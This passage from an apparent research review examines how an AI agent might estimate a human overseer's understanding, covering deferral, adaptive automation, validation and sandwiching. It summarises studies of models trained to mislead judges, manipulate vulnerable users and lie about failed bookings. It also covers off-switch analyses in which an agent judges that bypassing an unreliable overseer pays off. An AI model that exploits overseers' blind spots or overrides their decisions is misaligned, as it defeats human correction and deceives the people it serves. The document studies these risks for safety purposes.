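The assistant in this experiment knew exactly what each briefing had covered, while our agent would have to rely on an estimate. The alerts also didn't improve people's accounts of the scene afterwards, so an alert can help someone act in time without giving them the understanding they would need to explain the situation or hand it over.

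### Deferring to whoever is more likely to be right

A pause assumes that the developer should still make the decision. Learning to defer is a family of methods in which a system decides, for each case, whether to answer itself or leave the answer to a person. The standard version, from Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), trains a model to answer and to choose between itself and the person at the same time. If all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is to defer when

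P(the person is right) ≥ P(the model is right)

Suppose an automated check has an 85% chance of judging the migration correctly. The developer has a 90% chance if she understands the migration and a 55% chance if she doesn't. If *p* is the probability that she understands it, her overall chance is 0.55 + 0.35*p*, so the system should defer to her only if *p* is at least 0.86. A low comprehension estimate is therefore normally a reason not to defer to that person.

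A similar rule applies when the person decides whether to rely on the AI. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, give a correct decision a value of 1, a mistake a penalty of *β* and the effort of solving the task a cost of *λ*. A person who is right with probability *a* should accept the AI's answer when its confidence is at least

*a* − *λ* / (1 + *β*)

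If *λ* is 0.2 and *β* is 3, someone who is right 90% of the time should accept answers with at least 85% confidence, and someone who is right 60% of the time should accept those with at least 55%. Bansal and colleagues assume that people are rational and that each person's accuracy is the same in every case. A comprehension estimate could replace the assumption about accuracy, but it would also give our developer less say when she understands less.

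Choosing whether the person or the AI decides isn't always enough. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the machine sees one feature of a case and the expert sees another, so neither can work out the right answer alone. The migration could be such a case if the agent knows about the lock and the developer knows about the tax report. The agent should then ask her what else uses the column before either of them decides.

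### What the system has to know about the person

Learning to defer requires examples of the person's past decisions. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) states that its analysis assumes conditions stay the same after training, so it doesn't cover changes in the expert's behaviour. Some methods need less data. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses short assessments of each expert and reports needing up to 91.3% fewer expert labels.

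People's reliability can change within a day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a mammography study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The earlier *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) assumes that performance follows a set curve as work accumulates. Mou and colleagues instead use a neural network that learns how performance changes over time, using whether the person's recent answers were right.

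They tested it on image labelling with simulated experts, whose accuracy over a session followed that of three real annotators. The method raised accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points over a method that ignored time. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, although the smallest could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from learning when each annotator usually did worse. Removing all feedback about the annotators' recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points.

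A system that defers to people finds out whether a person was right only in the cases it leaves to them. If it stops deferring to a tired person, it can't tell when they have recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check. The problem is worse with migrations, because the agent may never find out whether an approval was sound.

New users are another difficulty. *L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) groups annotators who make similar mistakes into profiles and trains one model for each profile. A new user labels a small set of items with known answers, and the system uses those labels to match the user to a profile. That profile's model then combines its prediction with the user's answer instead of choosing between them.

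In a test on everyday photographs, users averaged 83.6% accuracy alone, 91.8% with the system but no profiles, and 98.9% with the system and profiles. The researchers simulated the users' answers from real annotators' error rates, so these figures don't show how people would behave. The system excludes users who are more accurate than its own model, because it might lower their accuracy.

Matching a new user took 200 images with known answers, 20 for each of ten categories. Our developer would never review 200 test migrations beforehand. A rougher version might work with a few profiles, such as reviewers who tend to miss locks and those who tend to miss what depends on a column.

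### Routing between AI and human raters

AI developers can use the same idea when they check AI output during training and evaluation. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), combined an AI rater with people recruited online to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI rater researched each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with the most common verdict.

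The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of several people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the people did better, with 71.3% right against the AI's 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers picked the 62% cut-off because it gave about the best result on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

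Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when raters also saw the AI's search results and the passages it had selected as evidence. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made raters more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. Later, when the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped. They were less accurate when they saw everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, than when they had no help. This somewhat supports the assumption that an explanation can make a developer who already understands a migration do worse.

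The routing depends only on the AI's confidence, not on what each rater understands about a given sentence. It worked because people were on average better than the AI at the cases it found hard. That may not be true for migrations. A change that confuses the agent could confuse the developer even more, in which case sending it to her would lower accuracy.

### Triggers in control rooms and cars

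Researchers in aviation and driving have built adaptive automation systems, which change how much of the work they do according to the situation or the operator's state. *Adaptive automation*, a study of distracted driving, lists five kinds of trigger: critical events, the operator's performance, models of the operator, bodily measurements and combinations of these. The study uses eye movements to decide when automation should engage and disengage.

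*Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* describes a 2016 system that uses air traffic controllers' brain signals to estimate their workload and trigger automated support. The system follows the usual approach, which *Neuroergonomics* describes as providing more automation when demands are high and less during normal operation.

*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* (2019) addresses a different problem: controllers who mostly watch automation can lose attention, situation awareness and skill. It describes a system that estimates their vigilance in real time from brain signals and eye movements, then adjusts the level of automation. The researchers tested the system with 14 people.

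A low comprehension estimate is ambiguous. Our developer may have too many changes to review, or she may have stopped reading because the last thirty were harmless. These situations may call for different responses, just as an overloaded controller needs the automation to take over some work, while a bored one may need more to do. Vogl (2026), in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, warns that detecting a change in an operator's state doesn't establish what it means, what will follow from it or whether the automation should intervene. Vogl proposes treating these as separate steps, each with its own evidence, and carrying the uncertainty from one step to the next.

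Some simple triggers have become law in cars. EU rules adopted in 2023 require a warning when a driver has looked away for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at 20 to 50 km/h. EU law requires such a system in all new cars from July 2026. Under UN Regulation 171, an assistance system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises must stop the car if the driver doesn't respond to increasingly urgent warnings.

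These rules work with a fixed time limit because looking away is easy to measure and usually dangerous. Like the controllers' systems, they mostly detect inattention, so they can miss a driver who is watching the road but hasn't realised that the car has misread a lane marking. Predicting how well a driver would take over is harder. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) describes an experiment that tried to predict this from eye movements and other bodily signals, but cautions that estimates of mental workload are hard to replicate and depend heavily on interpretation.

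An agent could copy the step-by-step response. If a destructive command has never appeared on the developer's screen, the agent could first point it out, then ask her a question about it, and finally refuse to run it on her approval alone. Pointing out the command deals with inattention, and the question checks whether she understands the command once she has seen it.

### How each response can fail

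The right response depends on why the developer probably doesn't understand:

| Response | Helps when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Pause or slowdown | She could understand with more time or a better explanation | She skips the explanation, or it leaves out what she is missing |
| Deferral | She knows something the agent doesn't | She relies on the agent's summary, so she adds no judgement of her own |
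| Escalation | Someone else has the missing knowledge and time to use it | The new reviewer understands no better |

An escalation can easily reach someone who has the authority to decide but doesn't understand the situation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as sending a decision to someone, or something, with higher authority and waiting for a response. For example, the head of engineering may be allowed to approve any migration without having heard of the tax report, while the junior colleague who wrote the report may have no authority to approve anything. The agent could get the facts from the colleague and the approval from the head of engineering.

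In the cost example, suppose a second reviewer catches 90% of faults and their time costs $60. Escalation then has an expected cost of $70, compared with $40 for pausing to explain the migration to the developer, so pausing is better. If the fault would cost $100,000, escalation costs $160 and the pause $220, so escalation is better. But if the second reviewer catches only 14% of faults, like a developer who doesn't understand the migration, escalation at the original fault cost costs $146, compared with $86 for accepting that developer's approval. The agent should therefore estimate the second reviewer's understanding too before escalating.

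The second reviewer also needs to understand what has already happened. In customer service, where handovers from AI to people are routine, products usually only pass on the record. Zhu and colleagues describe three examples. Microsoft Copilot Studio transfers the conversation history and relevant data, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread. The documentation for these products doesn't describe any test of whether the person taking over has understood what happened.

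Zhu and colleagues propose a "tested handover". Before anyone relies on the new team, its members explain the limits of their task, apply what they know, find the right experts and identify open questions. Any gaps lead to clarification and another check. The proposal, like the rest of their paper, is untested. It would probably take too long for a routine customer complaint, but before approving a migration, the administrator could at least say what will happen to the checkout.

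### Falling back to manual approval

Claude Code already has a trigger that returns control to a person. When the classifier in auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

The rule is easy to apply and limits how long an agent can keep trying risky actions. But it responds only to the agent's difficulties, so it returns the decision to the user whether or not they have followed the session. After repeated blocks, that decision is likely to be hard.

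Research on automation suggests this is a bad moment to hand over. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* explains that operators can be slower or less accurate when they take over from failed automation than when they have done the task themselves throughout. It cites a meta-analysis in which higher degrees of automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but weakened situation awareness and made people worse at taking over. Much of this research concerns operators who must react quickly, so a developer who can stop and read should do better.

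Anthropic's data are another reason for caution. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was harmful at the level of production damage. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4%. Users chose the mode themselves, so different kinds of work may explain part of the gap.

If our developer has left the agent running for an hour and the classifier has blocked three of its actions, a fourth request shouldn't look like an ordinary permission prompt. The agent could stop all work on the live database, show her the three actions and the reasons they were blocked, and ask her what the next command would do. It would lose little by waiting for her answer, since the shop can keep taking orders with the old table.

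## How can such an estimator be validated?

If an estimator gives a 55% chance that our developer understands a migration, nobody can look up whether she does, the way a weather forecaster can check whether it rained. Researchers have to check the estimate against a stand-in they can observe and that usually goes with understanding. If the stand-in is poor, an estimator can predict it very well and still be useless.

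### Three stand-ins for understanding

The easiest stand-in is whether she answers questions about the migration correctly. A quiz can miss important topics, and a right answer doesn't show that she would have used the fact while reviewing. People can also be right for the wrong reasons. In the first of two experiments by Recchia and colleagues, people answered difficult questions after talking to a chatbot. In 72 cases they were right although the chatbot had got the question wrong beforehand, which looks like successful oversight. But the researchers read the conversations and found that the person had caught contradictions or worked out the answer from what the chatbot told them in only 40 of these cases. In another 20, the chatbot had supported the right answer during the conversation. Of the remaining people, four seem to have given the opposite answer to the one they intended, six had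 learned nothing useful, one already knew the answer and one had asked an outside source.

Catching a planted error is closer to an overseer's real job, because it takes both knowledge and attention. Leike's (2023) talk on scalable oversight, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, describes a way to do this with work that is too hard to grade. Researchers take a real request and an AI's answer, make a copy of the answer with a flaw added, and show each reviewer one of the two versions at random. They know where the flaw is because they put it there. Reviewers should have to find the flaw, since someone who only says that the answer looks wrong may have noticed the editing rather than the flaw.

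The flaws also have to be hard enough to find. Leike suspects that the ones people wrote for an earlier study of summaries were too easy. Researchers can discard flaws that most reviewers catch, but the rest are harder to find than ordinary mistakes, so the catch rate no longer shows how often reviewers catch mistakes in everyday work. And when a reviewer misses a flaw, researchers can't tell whether the reviewer misunderstood it or never read it, as with the testers in Anthropic's study.

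The third stand-in is agreement with a better informed expert. If the database administrator reviews the same migration independently, she may raise problems that no quiz covers. But agreement on the verdict alone is weak evidence when reviewers approve nearly every request. Two reviewers who each approve 97% of requests at random will agree 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). A better test compares what each reviewer expects the migration to do. Even then, the expert can be wrong, and in this case she may not know about the tax report either.

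For migrations, the best everyday proxy for overseers' understanding is probably how well they predict the results of a trial run. A few planted errors can also test whether they use what they know. An estimator that predicts overseers' quiz answers but not which planted errors they catch has probably learned to estimate quiz performance rather than understanding.

### Sandwiching

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) proposed sandwiching, a method for AI alignment research that relies on expert judgement. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group then tries to get the model to produce results that match the more capable group's judgement. For example, people who can't program might supervise a coding model, or people who speak only English might supervise a translation into French.

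*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes the procedure in more detail and reports a trial of a simple version. In the full procedure, the non-experts get no help from the experts, who only judge the results at the end. The non-experts are therefore like people overseeing a system that knows more than they do, but the researchers can still find out whether the non-experts succeeded.

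The simple version used known answers in place of the experts. People could ask an AI assistant about specialised exam questions, or about a 5,000-word story for which they had only five minutes.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, correct | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model, correct | 75% | 77% |
| People's confidence alone | 54% | 38% |
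| People's confidence with the model | 80% | 75% |
| Group answers given 99% confidence, correct | 81% | 88% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model did alone, but 12% to 19% of the group's most confident answers were wrong. The results come from only four people per task, after the researchers excluded one more person from each group for doing too well without help. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which real overseers rarely do.

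The improvement may have had little to do with oversight. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that people who had longer conversations with the model about an exam question were less likely to get it right. Many may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, but it catches none of the model's mistakes on questions the person can't answer. It also helps less as models come to know everything their users know.

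In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model was right on three of each person's four questions. People who had talked to it were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. In the second experiment, 106 people spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online. Those who also received AI-written advice on what to check scored 73%, and those who didn't scored 74%.

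### Scoring estimates as well as answers

These experiments scored people's final answers. To test a comprehension estimator, researchers could have it estimate the probability that each person understands each case. The experts would then grade the person's reasons as well as their answer, and the researchers would compare the estimates with those grades.

Grading only the answers would count overseers who defer to the AI as overseers who understand. Suppose the AI is right in 75 of 100 cases. The overseer understands and answers correctly in half of all cases, and accepts the AI's recommendation in the other half. On average, 87.5 answers are right, but only 50 of those (57%) come from an overseer who understood. When the AI is wrong, only overseers who understood answer correctly.

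A sandwiching test should therefore include plenty of cases where the AI is wrong, but give them less weight when measuring calibration, because they are rarer in ordinary use than in the test. For migrations, junior developers could be the non-experts and the administrator the expert, and one in four migrations could contain a planted fault.

### A validation protocol

The whole test could run in this order:

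1. Define the decision and what a person must know to make it. "Approve a migration on the live database" is specific enough to test, while "understand the code" is not.
2. Choose the stand-in and the pass mark before collecting any data, so that nobody can pick whichever makes the estimator look best.
3. Hold out people and tasks together, as in EyeBench's hardest test, or only tasks if the estimator will serve a single developer.
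4. Measure calibration and discrimination on the held-out cases.
5. Compare the estimator with trivial baselines.
6. Let chance decide whether the trigger acts, and measure how many errors it prevents and how much time it costs.

The most important baseline is how hard the task is, measured by how often other people misunderstand it. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, the log-odds of a correct answer had a standard deviation of 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between people, so the variance between questions was about nine times as large. An estimator that only recognised hard questions could therefore score well without learning anything about the person. It would help a team choose which migrations need a second reviewer, but it wouldn't help them tell whether our developer is the one who needs help.

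Time spent is the other obvious baseline, but more time can accompany either better or worse performance. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who dealt with a planted error had spent longer on the task, whereas in Bowman and colleagues' data, longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers. An estimator should at least beat a simple model that uses both difficulty and time.

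A good score in step 4 doesn't show that acting on the estimate helps. In step 6, the estimator runs on every review, but when it flags one, a coin toss decides whether the agent pauses or accepts the approval. The agent should also pause on some unflagged reviews at random. If those pauses prevent just as many errors, pausing helps but the estimator adds nothing to it. The 2023 experiment by Ma, Lei and colleagues had no such comparison, so its benefit was hard to attribute to the estimates.

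This step is only practical with planted faults. In the earlier cost example, 49% of the developers flagged by an estimator with an AUROC of 0.90 understand the migration. The flagged developers would catch about 51% of faults without a pause and 80% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers need about 40 flagged reviews with a pause and 40 without, each containing a planted fault. If they wait for natural faults, which occur in 1% of migrations, they need about 6,500 flagged reviews in each condition.

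### How many cases are enough?

In Anthropic's study, 143 of 1,053 testers caught the dangerous command. The usual 95% interval for that share is

0.136 ± 1.96 × √(0.136 × 0.864 / 1,053) = 0.136 ± 0.021

or about 11.5% to 15.7%. This covers only the luck of which testers took part, not how they differ from developers working on their own code.

Showing that a failure is rare takes many cases, even if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a company wants to show that its estimator misses fewer than 1% of overseers who don't understand. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no miss in *n* cases would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. So the company would need about 300 cases without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. With one miss, it would need 473 cases.

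All of those cases have to be ones where the overseer didn't understand. To find 300 of them, the company has to test about 1,500 approvals if 20% are uninformed, or about 6,000 if 5% are. Most estimators would fail much sooner. With the flagging rule from the cost example, even an estimator with an AUROC of 0.90 misses 17% of misunderstandings, so it would almost certainly miss at least one of the first 30.

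Small tests also measure discrimination imprecisely. Suppose an estimator has an AUROC of 0.74, the break-even point in the cost example, on 100 reviews, 20 of them by people who didn't understand. Assuming bell curves as before, the 95% interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.86, so the estimator could be nearly useless or quite good.

These calculations treat every case as independent, but one person's mistakes tend to resemble each other. If each person contributes *m* cases and the correlation between them is *ρ*, then *n* cases carry only as much information as

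*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 300 cases from ten people and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 77. Reusing the same few migrations causes the same problem, and Recchia and colleagues' figures suggest that it may matter even more than reusing people.

### Too much trust, or trust in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that people who accept bad AI advice may trust the AI about the right amount but in the wrong cases. Researchers often conclude that such people trust the AI too much. The paper defines reliance as how often a person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from their own first judgement.

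Suppose our developer and the agent disagree about 100 yes-or-no questions. Fifty are about locks, where the agent is right 90% of the time. The other 50 are about what else uses a column, where the agent is right 30% of the time. The developer follows the agent on 40 of the lock questions and 30 of the column questions.

| Who decides | Times the agent's answer wins | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
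| Always the agent | 100 | 60 |
| An ideal reviewer | 50 | 80 |
| An ideal reviewer who must follow the agent 70 times | 70 | 72 |
| Our developer | 70 | 60 |

The ideal reviewer follows the agent on every lock question and on no column question, and gets 80 decisions right. Our developer gets 20 fewer. Eight of those are lost by following the agent too often, since even an ideal reviewer who followed it 70 times, as the developer did, would get only 72 right. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss. The other 12 are lost by following the agent on the wrong questions, which they call discrimination loss. They divide each loss by the most that combining the two judgements could gain. Here that is 20, because the better of the agent and the person alone gets 60 right, so the losses are 0.4 and 0.6.

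Telling her to trust the agent less could recover at most eight decisions, while showing her that it is weak on column questions could recover the rest. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with AI help. The original researchers had suspected that people relied on the AI too much. They did, but nearly all the loss in performance came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the people that even an ideal combination of the two would hardly have beaten the AI alone. No explanation, however well people understood it, could have made the team much better than the AI.

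The same distinction applies to a trigger that determines whether the agent accepts an approval or pauses. The team can change the threshold if the agent pauses too often, but only a better estimator will help if it pauses for the wrong people.

The framework would be harder to apply to migrations than to the example. It requires the reviewer's own judgement before they see the AI's, and asking for that may change how they review. It also requires an estimate of how well an ideal reviewer could do, which is difficult to make when every case is different. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit by treating the observed outcomes as if the ideal reviewer could have predicted them, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases.

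### People change after the test

In the Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, unaided raters were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in a later one. Jain and colleagues attribute this to practice, though less accurate raters may also have dropped out. An estimator calibrated on the first round would have underestimated raters' accuracy in the later round by nearly eight points, and a trigger based on it would have interrupted people who no longer needed help.

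The testers in Anthropic's study caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, so an estimator tested only on the start of each session would be too optimistic by the end. Its estimates can also become less accurate when a new version of the agent leaves different information out of its summaries. To catch these changes, a team could keep testing a small random sample of reviews and recheck calibration every few weeks. If only the calibration has drifted, readjusting the probabilities is enough.

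### Can simulated overseers replace people?

Language models can play the overseers, which makes large tests cheaper to run. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for sandwiching in web development. A simulated non-expert wanted a particular website and answered multiple-choice questions about it, and could say that a question was beyond them. A model then wrote the requirements, and another model graded how many of the user's wishes they met. When GPT-5 wrote the requirements, they met 67% of the wishes, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. The researchers also tested the method with real users, but models played both the non-expert and the expert in the main comparison.

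Simulations can lead to the wrong conclusion about people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. Most of the model judges showed no comparable gain. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Someone who had tested debate only on simulated judges might have abandoned a method that helps people.

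Both models began with far more right answers than the people, which is a problem when simulating someone who doesn't understand. Attempts to make models hold false beliefs had mixed results. KnowSim's simulated users, whose knowledge follows explicit rules, matched people better, though only in comparisons between groups.

In *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, a 2026 paper on a tool for simulating studies, 12 social scientists reconstructed published experiments and ran them on simulated participants. They found this useful for trying out a design but stressed that it can't replace evidence from people. For a comprehension estimator, a trial run with simulated developers could reveal that a question is ambiguous or that the software loses data, but the AUROC has to be measured with real developers.

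### When a system learns to raise the estimate

An estimator can pass every test in ordinary use and still fail once developers train an agent to get high estimates. Cotra describes a similar failure in earlier research that used RLHF to train a model to write summaries. With too much training, the summaries became repetitive and offensive. The researchers dealt with this by penalising summaries that strayed too far from human-written ones.

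For a comprehension estimator, the failure could look harmless. Suppose 60% of developers who understand a migration ask about the lock, compared with 20% of those who don't. If half of all developers understand, a question about the lock raises the estimate to 75%. Now suppose training leads the agent to end every summary with "Ask me how long the lock lasts." Nearly everyone then asks, whether or not they understand, so the question is no longer evidence of understanding. The true figure is now about 50%, but the estimator still gives 75%. Tests on earlier reviews wouldn't reveal this, because none of those summaries ended that way.

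A signal of understanding can also become useless as AI systems improve, even if no one trains against it. Many people in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment succeeded by catching the chatbot in a contradiction. The researchers warn that this strategy would probably fail against a model that is deceptive or consistently wrong. An estimator that had learned to treat careful cross-examination as a sign of understanding would then be overconfident that the overseer understood.

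Anthropic's work on its command classifier suggests a way to test for this. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks against the classifier and shared the successful ones. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version caught.

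To validate a comprehension estimator, a separate team could train an agent to raise the estimates, then test developers on questions that weren't in the agent's training. If the estimates rise but the developers' answers don't improve, the estimator isn't safe to train against. The team would need new questions each time, because an agent could learn to prepare people for the old ones without explaining anything else.

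## What risks come from an AI that models its overseer's understanding?

Even an estimator that passes these tests could do harm. If it correctly predicts that our developer won't notice the lock, it has also found a fault that would get past her. An agent could use that prediction to explain the lock to her, to hide it, or to justify not waiting for her decision. The estimator needs a lot of information about her to make such predictions, and her employer has to collect it.

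### Learning which errors people miss

Two experiments from 2024 showed that training can teach a system to exploit people's blind spots even if nobody builds an estimator of what those people understand. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used RLHF to train small language models. Some answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers, and another wrote Python programs. Then 35 people hired online and 10 students judged outputs from before and after the training. They had three minutes for an answer or ten for a program, and earned more when they were right.

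| Task | What training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | A model of people's judgements on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | A model of users' preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely made the outputs more correct. The judges spent at least as much time on the later outputs, so carelessness doesn't explain the increase.

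The reward for programs is especially relevant to a comprehension estimator because it was in effect a crude model of what people check. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. After training, wrong programs could pass every test the judges wrote and were harder to read. A comprehension estimator would be a much more detailed model of the same kind, with separate predictions for each person and topic.

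A system can also learn to treat vulnerable users differently from others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the language model Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as taking drugs. The researchers gave some users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the therapist, and these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their urges. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

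Selective behaviour like this is hard to detect. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than before on standard tests of flattery and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to stop the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. In another setting, the model learned to tell users that failed ticket bookings had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the first model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking. Probing a model's internal activity had detected a deliberately sabotaged model's bad code almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.993), but when Wen and colleagues tried the method on their own model, it did little better than chance.

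Williams and colleagues simulated their users, so their experiment can't show how many real people would reward harmful advice. Both experiments also used models far weaker than today's, but more capable models should find people's blind spots more easily. However, a comprehension estimator could provide information about evaluators' mistakes that their ratings don't contain, so not building one has risks too.

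### Keeping the estimator away from the agent

One protection is to separate the estimator from the agent that does the work. The agent would write the migration without seeing any estimates, and another system would decide whether to accept the developer's approval. This should help because, as Williams and colleagues note, a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will rate its work, so it can only exploit weaknesses that annotators share. A team could get the same benefit by choosing the reviewer after the agent has finished the migration.

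Keeping the estimates from the agent wouldn't remove every risk. Wen and colleagues' models had no information about individual judges, yet 71% to 90% of the judges made more mistakes after the training. An agent that talks to our developer can also infer a lot from her questions, and it can learn from the pauses. If short summaries lead to fewer pauses than long ones, training that rewards finished work will teach the agent to write short summaries, even if it never sees an estimate.

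An agent without access to the estimates also can't adapt its explanations to what the developer doesn't understand. A separate model could write the explanations instead, using the estimates and the results of a trial run, as long as its training doesn't reward it for getting approvals.

The other protection is to train the AI on a better reward than approval. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correct outputs, the models misled people far less often and became more accurate. For migrations, training could reward the agent when the developer correctly predicts what a trial run will show. Suppose that leaving the lock out of the summary raises her chance of approving from 80% to 95%, but lowers her chance of predicting the frozen checkout from 70% to 20%. Rewarding correct predictions would then favour explaining the lock, whereas rewarding approval would favour leaving it out.

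An agent rewarded only for being understood might avoid useful migrations that are hard to explain, much as the booking model learned to avoid bookings. Its training should therefore also reward work that turns out to be correct and useful.

### When a low estimate argues for ignoring the overseer

An agent can undermine its overseer's authority without deceiving her. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can allow the action or switch the robot off.

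Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.7 and −1 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a person who makes the right choice with probability *q*, it gains 1 when she allows a good action and loses 1 when she allows a bad one. Waiting is therefore worth

0.7*q* − 0.3(1 − *q*) = *q* − 0.3

If the overseer is always right, waiting for her is worth 0.7, so the robot has a good reason to leave its off switch enabled. But waiting beats acting only if *q*, the probability that she is right, is above 0.7. If the robot estimates that she is right 55% of the time, waiting is worth 0.25, and the robot does better by ignoring her.

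Sometimes that seems correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't show the child an off switch. More worryingly, the more confident the robot is, the more reliable a person has to be before it will wait for them. With these payoffs, a robot that is 95% sure its action is good will wait only for someone who is right more than 95% of the time, and one that is completely certain will wait only for someone who never makes a mistake.

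The calculation can also give the robot more reason to bypass a careful overseer than a careless one. Because 70% of the actions are good, an overseer who approves everything is right 70% of the time, and waiting for her is worth exactly as much as acting. An overseer who stops 90% of the bad actions but also half of the good ones is right only 62% of the time, so the robot has more reason to bypass him.

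Higher stakes reverse this. If a bad action is worth −10 instead of −1, acting is worth −2.3, and so is waiting for the person who approves everything. Waiting for the more suspicious person is worth 0.05, so the robot should ask her. If only the first person is available, it should switch itself off.

Later work generalizes the model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model people with limited rationality and find that an AI system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to longer tasks, in which the agent's reason to ask comes from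 learned rewards instead of built-in uncertainty about what the person wants.

In practice, the agent would have to estimate both its own reliability and the overseer's, and a single mistake could distort both estimates. Suppose the agent doesn't know about the tax report, and our developer refuses to let it delete the delivery region. She seems to the agent to have misunderstood a harmless command, so it lowers its estimate of her understanding just when her refusal is most valuable. Say she is right 85% of the time, and the agent is right 70% of the time but believes it is right 95% of the time. It calculates that acting is worth 0.90 and waiting 0.80, but the true values are 0.40 and 0.55.

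### Letting a low estimate only add caution

One proposed remedy is that a low estimate may make the agent more cautious but may never override a stop command:

| The developer's decision | High estimate | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | The migration runs | The agent pauses, explains or escalates |
| Refuses or says stop | The migration doesn't run | The migration doesn't run |
| Doesn't answer | The agent waits | The agent waits |

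The rule has a downside, because people sometimes stop good work. If our developer is right 60% of the time, waiting for her is worth 0.3 and acting is worth 0.4, so the rule loses 0.1 per decision. Of her twenty migrations a day, 14 would be good, and she would wrongly block five or six of them.

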